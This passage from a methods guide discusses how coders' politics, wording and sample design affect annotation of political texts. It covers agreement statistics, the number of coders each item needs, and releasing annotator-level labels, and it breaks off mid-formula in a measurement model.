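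When the party's name was visible, leaving out its position reduced the chance of a correct answer by 45 percentage points, and about 85 per cent of participants inferred a stance, mostly "against", from sentences that did not state one. The response options may explain some of these answers, because a person who answers "against" to "the tax system must be changed" may mean that Labour opposes the present system. Even so, most participants went beyond the text, whatever their distance from the party.

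An obvious remedy for party cues is to hide the party's name, which is known as masking. In the registered tests, masking did not reduce the effect of ideology in either country, but there was hardly any effect to reduce. In an unregistered exploratory analysis, masking helped mainly with underspecified sentences, which do not state a position. It reduced the loss in correct answers from 45 to 30 points, and the share of participants who read in a stance from 85 to 80 per cent. When van der Velden and colleagues analysed immigration separately, masking did not improve accuracy.

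The task was close to factual, since participants reported a party's position rather than judging whether the party was populist or hateful. A coder can dislike a policy and still recognise who supports it. The near-zero effect of ideological distance may therefore not hold for labels that require coders to judge the speaker.

### Comparing coders from different camps

If politics is the main cause of a split, two coders from the same camp should agree much more often than two from opposite camps. In the invented example, the five left-leaning and five right-leaning coders form 20 pairs within the camps and 25 pairs across them.

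| Sentence | Pairs from the same camp that agree | Pairs from opposite camps that agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |

On sentence A, the political split produces a large gap between same-camp and cross-camp agreement. On sentence B, the camps split their votes identically, and same-camp agreement is slightly lower only because coders aren't paired with themselves, which makes a noticeable difference in groups of five.

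Real coders seldom divide as sharply as they do on sentence A. In *What Sounds "Right" to Me?*, Shen and Rosé (2021) showed 158 crowd workers 630 pairs of Reddit posts about the same subject, such as a politician or party. One post in each pair came from a user active in left-leaning forums and the other from a user active in right-leaning ones. The workers had to say which post was more likely to come from someone on the left, or on the right.

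Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.39 among all coders, 0.43 among left-leaning coders, 0.37 among right-leaning coders and 0.33 among those in the centre. Sharing the same politics hardly improved agreement. Coders who rarely followed political news also agreed less (0.34) than those who followed it often (0.39), so knowledge of the subject may matter about as much as political leaning.

The camps still differed consistently. Shen and Rosé compared the majority answers of different groups and found that left-leaning and right-leaning coders differed on more pairs than any other two groups. The mismatches were concentrated on prominent subjects such as Joe Biden, Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Party. Coders were also reluctant to attribute abuse to their own side. When a post called Biden a "pedophile", for example, right-leaning coders were less likely than left-leaning ones to think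 its author was on the right. They may have been protecting their group's reputation, or may have had a different idea of how its members talk.

The wording of the posts seems to have affected agreement more than the coders' politics did. Shen and Rosé included 65 easier pairs, whose posts expressed more explicit or extreme attitudes, to check that workers knew enough about US politics. Alpha on these pairs was 0.73. Part of the increase over the other pairs is artificial, because workers who got too many of the easy pairs wrong were dropped, but it is many times larger than any gain from measuring agreement within one political camp.

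Webb Williams, Casas and colleagues (*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue*, 2025) found that coders' gender and political identity were associated with significantly different labels in two projects, one with images from the United States and the other with Dutch text. The pattern may vary by country. Vallejo Vera and Driggers, citing a 2023 version of the research, note that gender differences among American coders did not appear among Dutch ones. Webb Williams and colleagues recommend recording coders' characteristics whatever the task, and consider adjusting or weighting labels, or modelling groups separately.

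A high agreement score does not rule out such differences, because ten coders with the same background can agree with each other and still differ from everyone else. Van der Velden and colleagues call this annotator sample bias. According to Casas and Williams (2022), in *Labeler Characteristics Bias*, researchers usually check the score and move on if it is high enough.

### Election posts and vaccine regret

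For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 34 crowd workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election as conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. A post could receive several labels or none. They measured the association between each label and the coders' ideology using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The value was 0.27 for speculation, 0.17 for hate speech and 0.06 for conspiracy.

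Coders further to the right were more likely to label a post as hate speech and slightly less likely to label it as speculation. The correlations were small, at 0.14 and −0.07. Centrists used the speculation label most, so its use did not fall steadily from left to right.

The definitions may explain part of the pattern, because hate speech included false statements that damage a person's reputation, and speculation included unverified claims made for political advantage. A coder who believes an accusation against a candidate has less reason to label it hate speech or speculation than one who thinks it is a lie. Coders' politics can therefore affect their labels even when they apply the definitions conscientiously.

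The evidence is thin, however. Only six of the 34 coders were conservative and only three were Republicans, so one coder with unusual habits could strongly affect a group's average. The significance tests also treated about 3,000 labels as independent, although each coder supplied dozens of them, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026) balanced their coders much better in *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*. They collected 2,000 YouTube comments about Covid-19 vaccination and gave each one to a Democrat, a Republican and an Independent. The 201 coders decided whether a comment expressed regret about a vaccination, whether the person in it was vaccinated, and whether the writer was describing their own experience or someone else's.

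On regret, Fleiss' kappa was 0.45 for all coders together and 0.42 for Democrats and Republicans, so members of the two parties agreed about as well as coders did overall. Democrats and Independents agreed most (0.50). If a left–right divide had driven the disagreement, Democrats and Republicans should have agreed least, but Republicans and Independents did (0.37).

These figures cannot show whether coders from the same party would have agreed more, because each comment had only one coder from each party. The overall score therefore measures agreement across parties. Stanley and colleagues also ran a more informative test, looking for systematic differences in how the three groups used the labels. They found none for regret or vaccination status, but they did find one for whose experience the comment described, a question that seems less political than regret. Even on that question, Democrats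 and Republicans agreed as well as coders did overall, at 0.51.

A polarised topic does not necessarily produce polarised labels. Vaccination divides Americans by party, but the coders could recognise regret in "I wish I never got it" whatever they thought of vaccines, because they did not have to judge whether the regret was justified.

### When politics matters more than wording

A coder's politics are most likely to matter when the label depends on her beliefs about the world outside the text, such as whether an accusation is true, whether a group deserves protection, or what the people on her own side are like. Wording is likely to matter more when the label records what someone stated and the statement is incomplete. These conclusions rest on comparisons between studies that used different coders, countries and measures. No experiment here asked the same politically balanced group of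 coders both kinds of question about the same texts, which would be a more direct test.

Vague wording divides coders along political lines only if the political camps have different ideas about what it leaves out. Most of van der Velden and colleagues' participants filled in the missing information the same way, and a party's name can lead coders with different views to the same inference. Krugman's sentence might divide coders politically, because people who trusted Trump and people who feared him would imagine different methods of winning.

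Even a modest political difference between coders can distort the share of posts labelled hateful. Suppose right-leaning coders label 30 per cent of posts as hateful and left-leaning coders label 20 per cent. If the public is split equally between the two camps, a representative group of coders would average 25 per cent. If only a fifth of the coders are right-leaning, the average will be 22 per cent. The error is (q − p) × d, where q is the share of right-leaning people among the coders, p is their share in the public, and d is the right-leaning coders' rate minus the left-leaning coders' rate. Random slips tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows, but this error stays the same unless the mix of coders changes. It counts as an error only if the labels should represent the public.

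Sentences A and B therefore need different checks. Sentence A contains the accusation that "a self-serving judiciary" set aside what honest citizens voted for. The ten coders had no definition of populism, so those who thought the court was right may have answered differently from those who thought it was wrong. If the team gives new coders from both camps a detailed codebook and the gap between the camps disappears, the original coders were probably judging whether the complaint was justified rather than identifying populist ideas. For sentence B, the team can show the coders the rest of the speech. If most then agree on whom the speaker meant by "us", the original split came from missing context, and recruiting a different mix of left-leaning and right-leaning coders would not have removed it.

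## Choosing coders and recording their labels

Researchers can make checks like these only if they planned for them. A team whose coders all came from one camp, for example, cannot compare camps afterwards.

### Whom the coders can speak for

In prescriptive coding, the labels should follow the codebook, so experts and trained students are a natural choice, even if they don't resemble the public. In descriptive coding, the coders are a sample, and their answers describe only the kind of people the team recruited. For example, *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) cites research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech.

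Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms, are not a cross-section of the public. Researchers can correct part of this with quotas. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 labels on tasks such as rating offensiveness and politeness from 1,484 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. The coders' backgrounds, including education, which earlier research had neglected, played a significant role in their judgements. A sample matched on sex, age and race can still contain too many supporters of one party, so a study of political labels also needs a quota for party or ideology.

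Recruiting equal numbers of coders from the left and the right works well for comparing the two groups. But if the public is not evenly split, the team has to weight the answers before it reports an overall share.

Quotas can also exclude people who don't fit the categories. Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, paid American crowd workers to decide whether social media posts were political. They left out anyone who identified as a conservative Democrat or a liberal Republican, because there were too few to analyse. Their results therefore describe only people whose ideology and party match in the usual way.

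Tests that screen out careless workers can shift the political balance too. In the invented example, a test with "populist" as the correct answer for sentence A would reject four of the five right-leaning coders and none of the left-leaning ones. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a safer method. In a pilot for one of its two tasks, 15 people labelled 19 quotes, and the researchers made test questions only from labels that 13 or 14 of them agreed on. By that standard, sentences C and D would be suitable tests. The pilot group has to be politically mixed, because otherwise its consensus may be the opinion of one camp.

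### Coding alone or together

Coders usually work alone. In *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), seven coders instead discussed their work while they labelled 11,973 comments from news sites for qualities such as curiosity, respect and moral outrage. The coders trained in small groups for three 90-minute sessions and helped refine the definitions. After that the definitions stayed fixed, but each group met weekly with a researcher to go over difficult examples.

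Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was on average 0.25 higher than in an earlier dataset whose crowd workers had no such contact. It rose from 0.30 to 0.53 for moral outrage and from 0.19 to 0.63 for curiosity. The coders, their training and the selection of comments all differed between the projects, so discussion may account for only part of the gain. The coders' politics may also have contributed, since none identified as centrist or right of centre. One wrote that it was very hard to stay unbiased about "very far right politics".

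The method is expensive. Each coder worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks at $15 an hour or more, which comes to at least $2,550 per person, and a skilled researcher had to run the meetings.

Discussion can expose a misread rule or supply a fact that one coder lacked. It can also lead coders to adopt a colleague's opinion. According to Briefly's *Working in groups can help Republicans and Democrats agree on controversial content*, Centola and Guilbeault asked more than 600 people with diverse political views to classify controversial social media posts. Those who worked in groups reached near-perfect agreement on what should stay online, while those who worked alone reached 38 per cent. The agreement alone doesn't show whether the groups found better answers or settled on whichever one spread first.

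*PairWise*, by Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, describes a system that makes coders accountable to each other. Two crowd workers label the same post at the same time, and each can see the other's answers, mouse movements and political affiliation. The designers expected coders to restrain their biases when a colleague was watching, and they planned an experiment to test this. A coder might instead give the answer she thinks her colleague wants. Duan, Ho and Yin, in *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, studied whether contact between workers with different views reduces bias. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues read the results as a sign that it may help with some biases.

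Researchers can also combine different views without having coders meet. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2023) had people label posts alone, then grouped their answers in twos and threes. A post counted as political if at least one person in the group said so. The odds of a correct decision were more than twice as high for groups with mixed political affiliations as for groups whose members shared an affiliation.

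However, this is weak evidence for mixed teams. If one yes is enough to label a post political, a team should find more of the political posts than its members do individually, but the article reports that teams found about 40 per cent and individuals nearly 70 per cent. The analysis also did not account for team size, although a team of three is more likely to be mixed than a team of two.

In prescriptive coding, a reasonable compromise is for coders to discuss examples during training, label alone, and discuss hard cases only after the team has saved their first answers. If a coder then changes an answer, the team should keep both versions. In descriptive coding, discussion before labelling alters the opinions researchers want to measure.

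### How many coders an item needs

Suppose a share p of a large population would call a sentence populist, and a team picks k people from that population at random. Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. A single answer then has a variance of p(1 − p). If the coders answer independently, their total has a variance of kp(1 − p). Dividing the total by k turns it into a share and divides the variance by k², which leaves p(1 − p)/k. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the coders' share and the population's:

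SE = √(p(1 − p)/k)

If 60 per cent of the population would say yes, the share of randomly chosen coders who say yes has a standard error of 28 percentage points with 3 coders, 15 with 10 and 7 with 50. Halving the error takes four times as many coders. A vote of six to four for yes among ten randomly chosen coders is consistent with a population share anywhere from roughly 30 to 80 per cent, so it cannot establish which answer most people would give.

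Majority votes are unreliable for the same reason. With three coders, the minority's label wins if at most one says yes, which has a probability of 0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.35. The probability is still 0.25 with 11 coders and about 0.07 with 51.

Comparing political camps takes still more coders. Suppose 80 per cent of left-leaning people and 40 per cent of right-leaning people would answer yes about a given sentence. With five coders from each camp, the standard error of the gap is √(0.8 × 0.2/5 + 0.4 × 0.6/5) = 0.28, which is large relative to the true gap of 0.4. With 50 from each camp, it falls to 0.09. A small team can still detect a political pattern that recurs over many sentences, but it should not draw conclusions from the split on a single sentence.

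All these figures assume that coders answer independently. If coders influence each other, for example by talking, and their answers to an item have a correlation of r, then k coders provide as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, ten coders provide less information than three independent ones.

### More items or more coders per item

Most projects use three to five coders per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) attributes the usual three to convention rather than measurement. With a fixed budget, each extra coder on one item leaves one fewer label for other items, so the best number of coders per item depends on what the team wants to estimate.

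Suppose a team can collect 3,000 labels to measure how populist a party's speeches are on average, and the share of people who would call a sentence populist averages 0.3 across the party's sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If different coders label each sentence, the variance of the estimated average is 0.09/N + 0.12/(Nk), where N is the number of sentences and k is the number of coders per sentence. Because Nk is fixed at 3,000, the second term is constant and only N affects the variance. With 1,000 sentences and three coders each, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. With 60 sentences and 50 coders each, it is 3.9 points, although the team would know far more about each sentence.

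Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a similar result for testing classifiers. A team that wants to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers, and has a large enough budget, should buy one label each for as many items as possible. If labels are right with probability q, the measured lead of the better classifier is, on average, its true lead multiplied by 2q − 1. Taking the majority vote of three coders increases the measured lead by a factor of at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73, which is a larger gain. The proof assumes that each item has a correct label, the one that most of the population would choose, and that any coder is more likely to be right than wrong. If 40 per cent of coders disagree with the majority about a sentence, the proof therefore treats their labels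 as noise.

The advice changes if a model has to match the whole label distribution. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used patterns of disagreement from five datasets to simulate a model that answered as the coders did and a slightly distorted one, then calculated how many labels it took to tell them apart. For toxic comments, a test based on majority labels needed 2,500 labels and worked best with one per comment. A test that compared full distributions needed 1,000 labels and worked best with 120 per comment.

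That is a test set of about eight comments. Eight comments may be enough to separate two simulated models, but eight sentences are too few to describe a party's speeches. The number of labels needed also varies greatly by topic. In similar simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that 500 labels were needed for a toxicity dataset and 10,000 for one on hate speech about Brexit.

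In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used pairs of sentences for which 100 coders had each judged whether the second followed from the first. Kohli trained models on the answers of smaller groups and measured how much of the benefit of all 100 coders remained.

| Coders per item | Benefit kept for matching the label distribution | Benefit kept for ranking items by disagreement |
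|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A model thus learns a good deal from three coders' labels about the typical split, but much less about which items are divisive. A dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations showed the same pattern. Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so it is unclear from the experiment whether the money would have been better spent on more items.

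The total number of coders matters as well as the number per item. Some coders label sentences "populist" more readily than others, and having the same coders label more sentences does not average this out. If the rate at which coders use the label varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a fixed team of five adds an error of about 4.5 points to a party's average, whether the team reads 100 sentences or 100,000. Sharing the work among 50 coders reduces this error to about 1.4 points.

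*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can underestimate how many labels they need if they ignore which items share coders. In one dataset of toxic comments, the same people labelled all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation treated every comment's coders as a fresh sample, 500 labels were enough to detect the worse of two models by its accuracy, compared with 2,500 when it kept the batches together.

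A project with several aims can mix designs by collecting one or two labels for most items, spread across a large pool of coders, and 20 or more for each item in a random subset to show how people disagree.

### A table with one row per answer

The most useful format has one row for each coder's answer to each item. The invented project might have produced rows like these with a fuller answer form.

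| Coder | Item | Position in the coder's sequence | Answer | Confidence (1–5) | Seconds | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c03 | A | 4 | populist | 4 | 12 | citizens against judges |
| c03 | A | 37 | populist | 5 | 6 | same as before |
| c08 | A | 11 | not populist | 4 | 15 | only criticises a ruling |
| c08 | B | 2 | cannot tell | 2 | 21 | who is "us"? |
| c05 | B | 19 | populist; not populist | 3 | 18 | depends on who "us" is |

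Recording the coder's identifier with each label links all of one person's answers, so researchers can spot someone who says yes unusually often. Recording each item's position in the coder's sequence helps them detect fatigue, if each coder sees the items in a different random order. Very short response times suggest careless clicking, though easy sentences also take little time.

"Cannot tell" needs its own code so that it isn't confused with "no" or a skipped item. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues included an "unclear" option in *PairWise* and asked coders to explain each decision in writing. A short explanation can show that two coders read a sentence differently, which their labels alone would not. If coders can give several answers, coder c05 can report both readings of sentence B instead of choosing one at random. Showing a coder the same sentence twice, as with c03 and sentence A,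 helps to distinguish slips from settled judgements.

A second table describes the coders.

| Coder | Left–right position (0–10) | Trust in the courts (0–10) | Age group | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c03 | 2 | 8 | 30–44 | degree |
| c05 | 4 | 6 | 45–59 | no degree |
| c08 | 8 | 3 | 45–59 | degree |

Attitudes can explain more than demographics if they concern the subject of the text. Sentence A attacks judges, so trust in the courts may predict a coder's label better than her age, or even her party. Researchers have to choose the attitude questions before the work starts and decide when to ask them. In 2023, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues asked about politics first and then displayed each worker's orientation on the screen during the task, which may have reminded people which side they were on. Asking afterwards avoids this, but the texts may then influence the answers.

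A third table can hold each item's text and source. The team should also record the codebook version, the exact wording of the question, and whether coders could see the party's name.

### Publishing individual labels

Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which researchers release labels: a single label per item, the distribution of labels for each item, every coder's labels under an anonymous identifier, and those labels together with information about the coders. They also measured how well majority labels represent different coders. In a dataset on emotions, 27 of 82 coders had very low agreement with the majority (a kappa below 0.3) about which texts expressed disgust. In a dataset on positive and negative sentiment, White coders agreed with the majority label more than Black coders did, with an average kappa of 0.42 compared with 0.37. Agreement with the majority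 label did not differ significantly among conservatives, moderates and liberals.

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing each coder's labels, preferably anonymously, and including coders' backgrounds "when viable to do so responsibly". They also recommend documenting how the team recruited coders and assigned items to them.

The second recommendation is hard to follow when the data include coders' political opinions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation places these in a special category of personal data with stricter rules. Those rules still apply if a team replaces names with codes but keeps the list that links the two. A few personal details can also identify a coder. Two sexes, five age groups, four levels of education and three party groups make 120 combinations, more than most projects have coders, so many coders will be the only one with their profile. The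 risk is greatest for a small team of students at a named university, because their colleagues know who took part.

Summary figures can also expose individual coders' answers. If the team reports that all five left-leaning coders called sentence A populist, anyone who knows that a particular person was one of the five also knows her answer. Even without a column for party, a long series of labels on political posts may reveal a coder's views.

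Coders should therefore consent separately to taking part and to the publication of their individual answers. Some will refuse. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues told workers that they were moderating posts for a real website that was banning political content, then revealed the deception and asked for consent to use the data. They report that 190 of 627 people declined, although the article's participant counts don't add up. If refusals are more common in one camp, they change the sample's political balance, so a team should compare the camps' refusal rates if it can do so without using data from people who declined.

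Before release, the team can replace coders' platform identifiers with new random ones, because the originals may link coders to other datasets. It can also drop exact times of day, remove revealing remarks from the written reasons, and merge categories until every published profile fits at least five or ten people. If merging leaves only "left" and "right", however, researchers cannot use the file to check whether trust in the courts explains the split on sentence A. The team can keep that detail available by publishing the labels openly and storing the table of coders' attitudes in a restricted archive, which researchers can use only after agreeing not to identify anyone.

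## Measuring agreement and separating error from interpretation

An agreement score measures how much coders disagree but not why, so a careless team and a politically divided one can get the same score. Researchers who have every coder's answers can also check who disagrees about what, and whether coders give the same answers when asked again.

### Calculating alpha for the four sentences

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often coders disagree with how often they would disagree if their labels had nothing to do with the texts. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

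α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance.

For yes-or-no labels, D_o is the share of coder pairs that disagree, averaged over the items. Ten coders form 45 pairs. On sentence A, each of the six who said yes disagrees with each of the four who said no, so 24 pairs, or 53 per cent, disagree. Sentence B also has 24 disagreeing pairs, and C and D have none. So D_o = (0.533 + 0.533 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.267.

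D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random without replacement from all 40 (22 yes and 18 no) differ, which is 2 × 22 × 18/(40 × 39) = 0.508. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.267/0.508 = 0.47. If some labels are missing, each item counts in proportion to the number of labels it has, and items with only one label are excluded because there is no second label to compare.

The same calculation works for each camp.

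| Coders | Yes labels | D_o | D_e | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 22 of 40 | 0.267 | 0.508 | 0.47 |
| Left-leaning | 13 of 20 | 0.150 | 0.479 | 0.69 |
| Right-leaning | 9 of 20 | 0.250 | 0.521 | 0.52 |

Coders agree more within each camp than all ten do together, because the split over sentence A largely disappears within each camp. If A's six yes votes had instead come from three coders in each camp, the overall alpha would still be 0.47, since it depends only on the totals, but alpha within each camp would fall to 0.42.

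Alpha also depends on the mix of items. If the team added six more procedural sentences like D, and all ten coders rejected them, alpha would rise from 0.47 to 0.69, even though no coder had changed their mind about A or B. Alpha is therefore hard to compare between collections with different shares of easy items.

### What the thresholds were meant to protect

Many researchers regard an alpha of 0.8 as good and 0.67 as just acceptable. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the higher figure to Krippendorff's 1980 remark that, in content analysis, correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. The threshold was meant to keep researchers from relying on data too noisy to show a relationship.

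Baden and colleagues note that some looser guidelines accept scores just above 0.4. They also cite a simulation in which weaker agreement was sometimes enough for large samples, but detecting subtle patterns in small samples required high agreement. The Bundestag coders reached only 0.24 for people-centrism, which is below even the loosest of these standards, although they could justify their choices.

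In descriptive coding, a low alpha may simply mean that the public is divided. To test this, a team can randomly split its coders in half and check whether the same sentences divide both groups.

### Random and patterned disagreement

Krippendorff made his rule conditional on the disagreement being random. An invented example shows why. Two coders label 100 sentences from each of two parties, and 30 of each party's sentences are populist according to the codebook. If each coder mislabels a random tenth of the sentences, alpha is about 0.60 and about 34 per cent of each party's sentences are labelled populist. Both scores are slightly too high, but the comparison between the parties is fair. If instead one coder makes no mistakes and the other wrongly labels 38 extra sentences from one party as populist, alpha is again about 0.60, but averaging the two coders' labels gives that party 49 per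 cent and the other 30 per cent.

Reidsma and Carletta showed that patterned errors can also mislead people who train classifiers. They generated 3,000 artificial examples, each with a correct label from a set of five, and then corrupted the labels to imitate coders' errors. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

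When the errors were random, the network scored better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because it had no pattern of errors to learn. Researchers with only the coders' labels would have underestimated its accuracy. When the simulated coders overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. It then matched the coders' labels more often than the correct ones, so the usual test against the coders' labels would have overstated its accuracy.

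When the input very strongly predicted the correct label, test scores were inflated only below a kappa of about 0.55, but when the link was weak, they could be inflated even above 0.8. An agreement score of 0.8 therefore does not guarantee that a classifier is as good as its test result.

The simulation assumes one correct label per item, so it treats every pattern in the disagreement as error. In a study of public opinion, a political pattern in the disagreement may itself be the finding. The classifier will learn the pattern whether it is error or a finding, so researchers need to know it is there.

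Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's on the items where they disagree. This can work with three or more categories, but it is useless with yes-or-no labels, because when two coders disagree, one label always determines the other. A team can instead count how often each coder said yes in those disagreements. If coder c03 said yes in 18 of 20 disagreements with coder c08, then c03 applies the label more readily. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about four times in 10,000.

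### Asking the same coders again

A coder who labels the same text differently a second time has made a mistake, changed her mind or never had a settled view. Researchers seldom check for such contradictions. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported how well coders agreed with themselves.

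The researchers then had 16 crowd workers label 50 texts for each of four tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. The workers contradicted themselves about 25 per cent of the time overall, and 31 per cent when labelling sentiment as positive or negative. Two different workers disagreed with each other 33 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier coders had disagreed about, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary material.

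Abercrombie and colleagues proposed reading the two kinds of agreement together.

| | Coders agree with each other | Coders disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Coders repeat their own answers | straightforward item | differing views |
| Coders change their own answers | shared errors, or a change in values | ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work |

The grid is plausible, but it failed when its creators tested it. Two researchers classified the texts as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, and these categories were not significantly related to the coders' consistency. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks), so the categories may be as much at fault as the grid. A team can use the grid to choose which items to examine, but it should not classify them by the grid alone.

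Self-agreement does allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from slips. Let w be the share of items on which coders contradict themselves, D the share on which two coders disagree, and d the share on which their settled views differ. If coders all slip equally often and independently, two coders with the same settled view will disagree as often as one coder disagrees with herself, which is w. Two with opposite views will disagree unless exactly one of them slips, so they disagree with probability 1 − w. Then D = (1 − d)w + d(1 − w), which gives

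d = (D − w)/(1 − 2w)

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports an experiment in which 22 German speakers who were fluent in English judged whether 96 texts were hateful, then did so again two to eight weeks later. They contradicted themselves on 25.5 per cent of the texts and disagreed with each other on 35.8 per cent. For these figures, the formula gives d = 0.103/0.49 = 0.21, so their settled views would have differed on about a fifth of the texts.

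The estimate is approximate. Some coders may have had no settled view of a text, and consistency ranged from 20 to 92 per cent across coders. Random clicking on a yes-or-no question would produce about 50 per cent consistency, so something other than carelessness must explain the lowest score. Half the texts appeared in the other language the second time, but this did not make the coders less consistent.

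The gap between rounds has to be long enough for coders to forget their answers. *Consistency is Key* reviews research in which consistency declined as the gap grew from minutes to days, and from one week to a month. In the hate speech experiment, the few coders who returned after more than two weeks were no less consistent than the others, so two weeks is a reasonable minimum. Coder c03 gave sentence A the same label again 33 items later, which may show only that c03 remembered the first label.

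A coder's labels can also change because she has learned from the work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a project on social influence techniques in which coders labelled the same texts before and after the main work. If a coder's changes mostly go in one direction, she has probably adopted a new standard, because random mistakes should go in both directions.

Even an expert can label inconsistently when the categories are loosely defined. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and assign each a function, such as "exchange" or "disruption", three times over periods of five weeks to ten months. The expert had invented the scheme but had not defined the functions beyond naming them. Kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions.

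### Agreement within and between groups

If each coder gives the same answers when asked again, but coders still disagree with each other, the next step is to check whether the disagreement is related to the groups they belong to. *GRASP* (2023) reports a Group Association Index, which divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A value above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

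In the invented example, left-leaning and right-leaning coders disagree in 32 per cent of cross-camp pairs, averaged over the four sentences. Left-leaning coders say yes 65 per cent of the time and right-leaning coders 45 per cent, so 51.5 per cent of these pairs would disagree by chance (0.65 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.45). Corrected for chance, agreement between the camps is therefore 1 − 0.32/0.515 = 0.38. The index is 0.69/0.38 = 1.8 for the left and 0.52/0.38 = 1.4 for the right. If A's yes votes had come equally from both camps, the index would be 0.8 for each.

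Values below 1 occur in real data too. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) compares how Democrats, Republicans and Independents judge offensiveness. Democratic men had an index of 0.635, so they agreed less with each other than with other coders.

Small groups also produce splits that look political by chance. If six of ten coders say yes and politics is irrelevant, five or more of the six will still come from the same camp about 5 per cent of the time. Among 200 sentences that split six to four, about ten would look like sentence A. A team can check for this by shuffling the camp labels among its coders many times and counting how often the shuffled camps differ as much as the real ones.

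### Asking coders for reasons

Comparing groups of coders shows who disagrees, but not whether a group is making a consistent error or interpreting the text differently. Coders' reasons help to distinguish the two. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 500 sentence pairs built for this purpose. Four coders decided whether the first sentence of each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each.

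At least a month later, the same four coders saw all 1,933 labels and the reasons given for them, including their own, without names attached. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the coders who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

In one pair, the first sentence gave the price of a newspaper insert as perhaps 5 or 6 cents, and the second gave it as up to $5. One coder labelled this an implication, with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". In the second round, all four coders rejected that reason, including the one who wrote it. Another coder chose contradiction because the text said cents, not dollars, but later withdrew the label, although two colleagues accepted the reason.

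| Labels kept | Number of labels | Alpha | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 1,933 | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose own coder still accepted the reason | 1,712 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those whose reason at least two of the other three coders accepted | 1,601 | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Coders withdrew 11 per cent of their labels, and alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. By the coders' own account, therefore, much of the disagreement was error, but a good deal remained. Deleting labels that most colleagues rejected raised alpha further, to 0.69, but this is weaker evidence of error because such deletions tend to raise agreement whether or not the labels are wrong.

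Withdrawing a label is also an imperfect sign of error. The coders saw their colleagues' reasons before they judged their own, so some may have given up a defensible minority reading. In a political task, others might defend a careless label because it suits their side. A team can reduce the first problem by having coders review their own reasons before they see anyone else's.

### A model for shared and individual truths

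The four coders' judgements of each other's work also allow a statistical test of whether a task has one truth. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* adapts a model from psychology and survey research. If each item has a single true label, the label that coder i gives item j on occasion t is

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true label and β_j is the difficulty of the item, which affects every coder. The term ρ_i represents the coder's lasting tendencies, such as strictness or lack of expertise, and σ_ijt represents passing influences such as fatigue. Since labels are categories rather than quantities, the sum represents the coder's underlying tendency to answer correctly, and a curve converts it into a probability.

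If different coders can hold different truths, μ_j is replaced by

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

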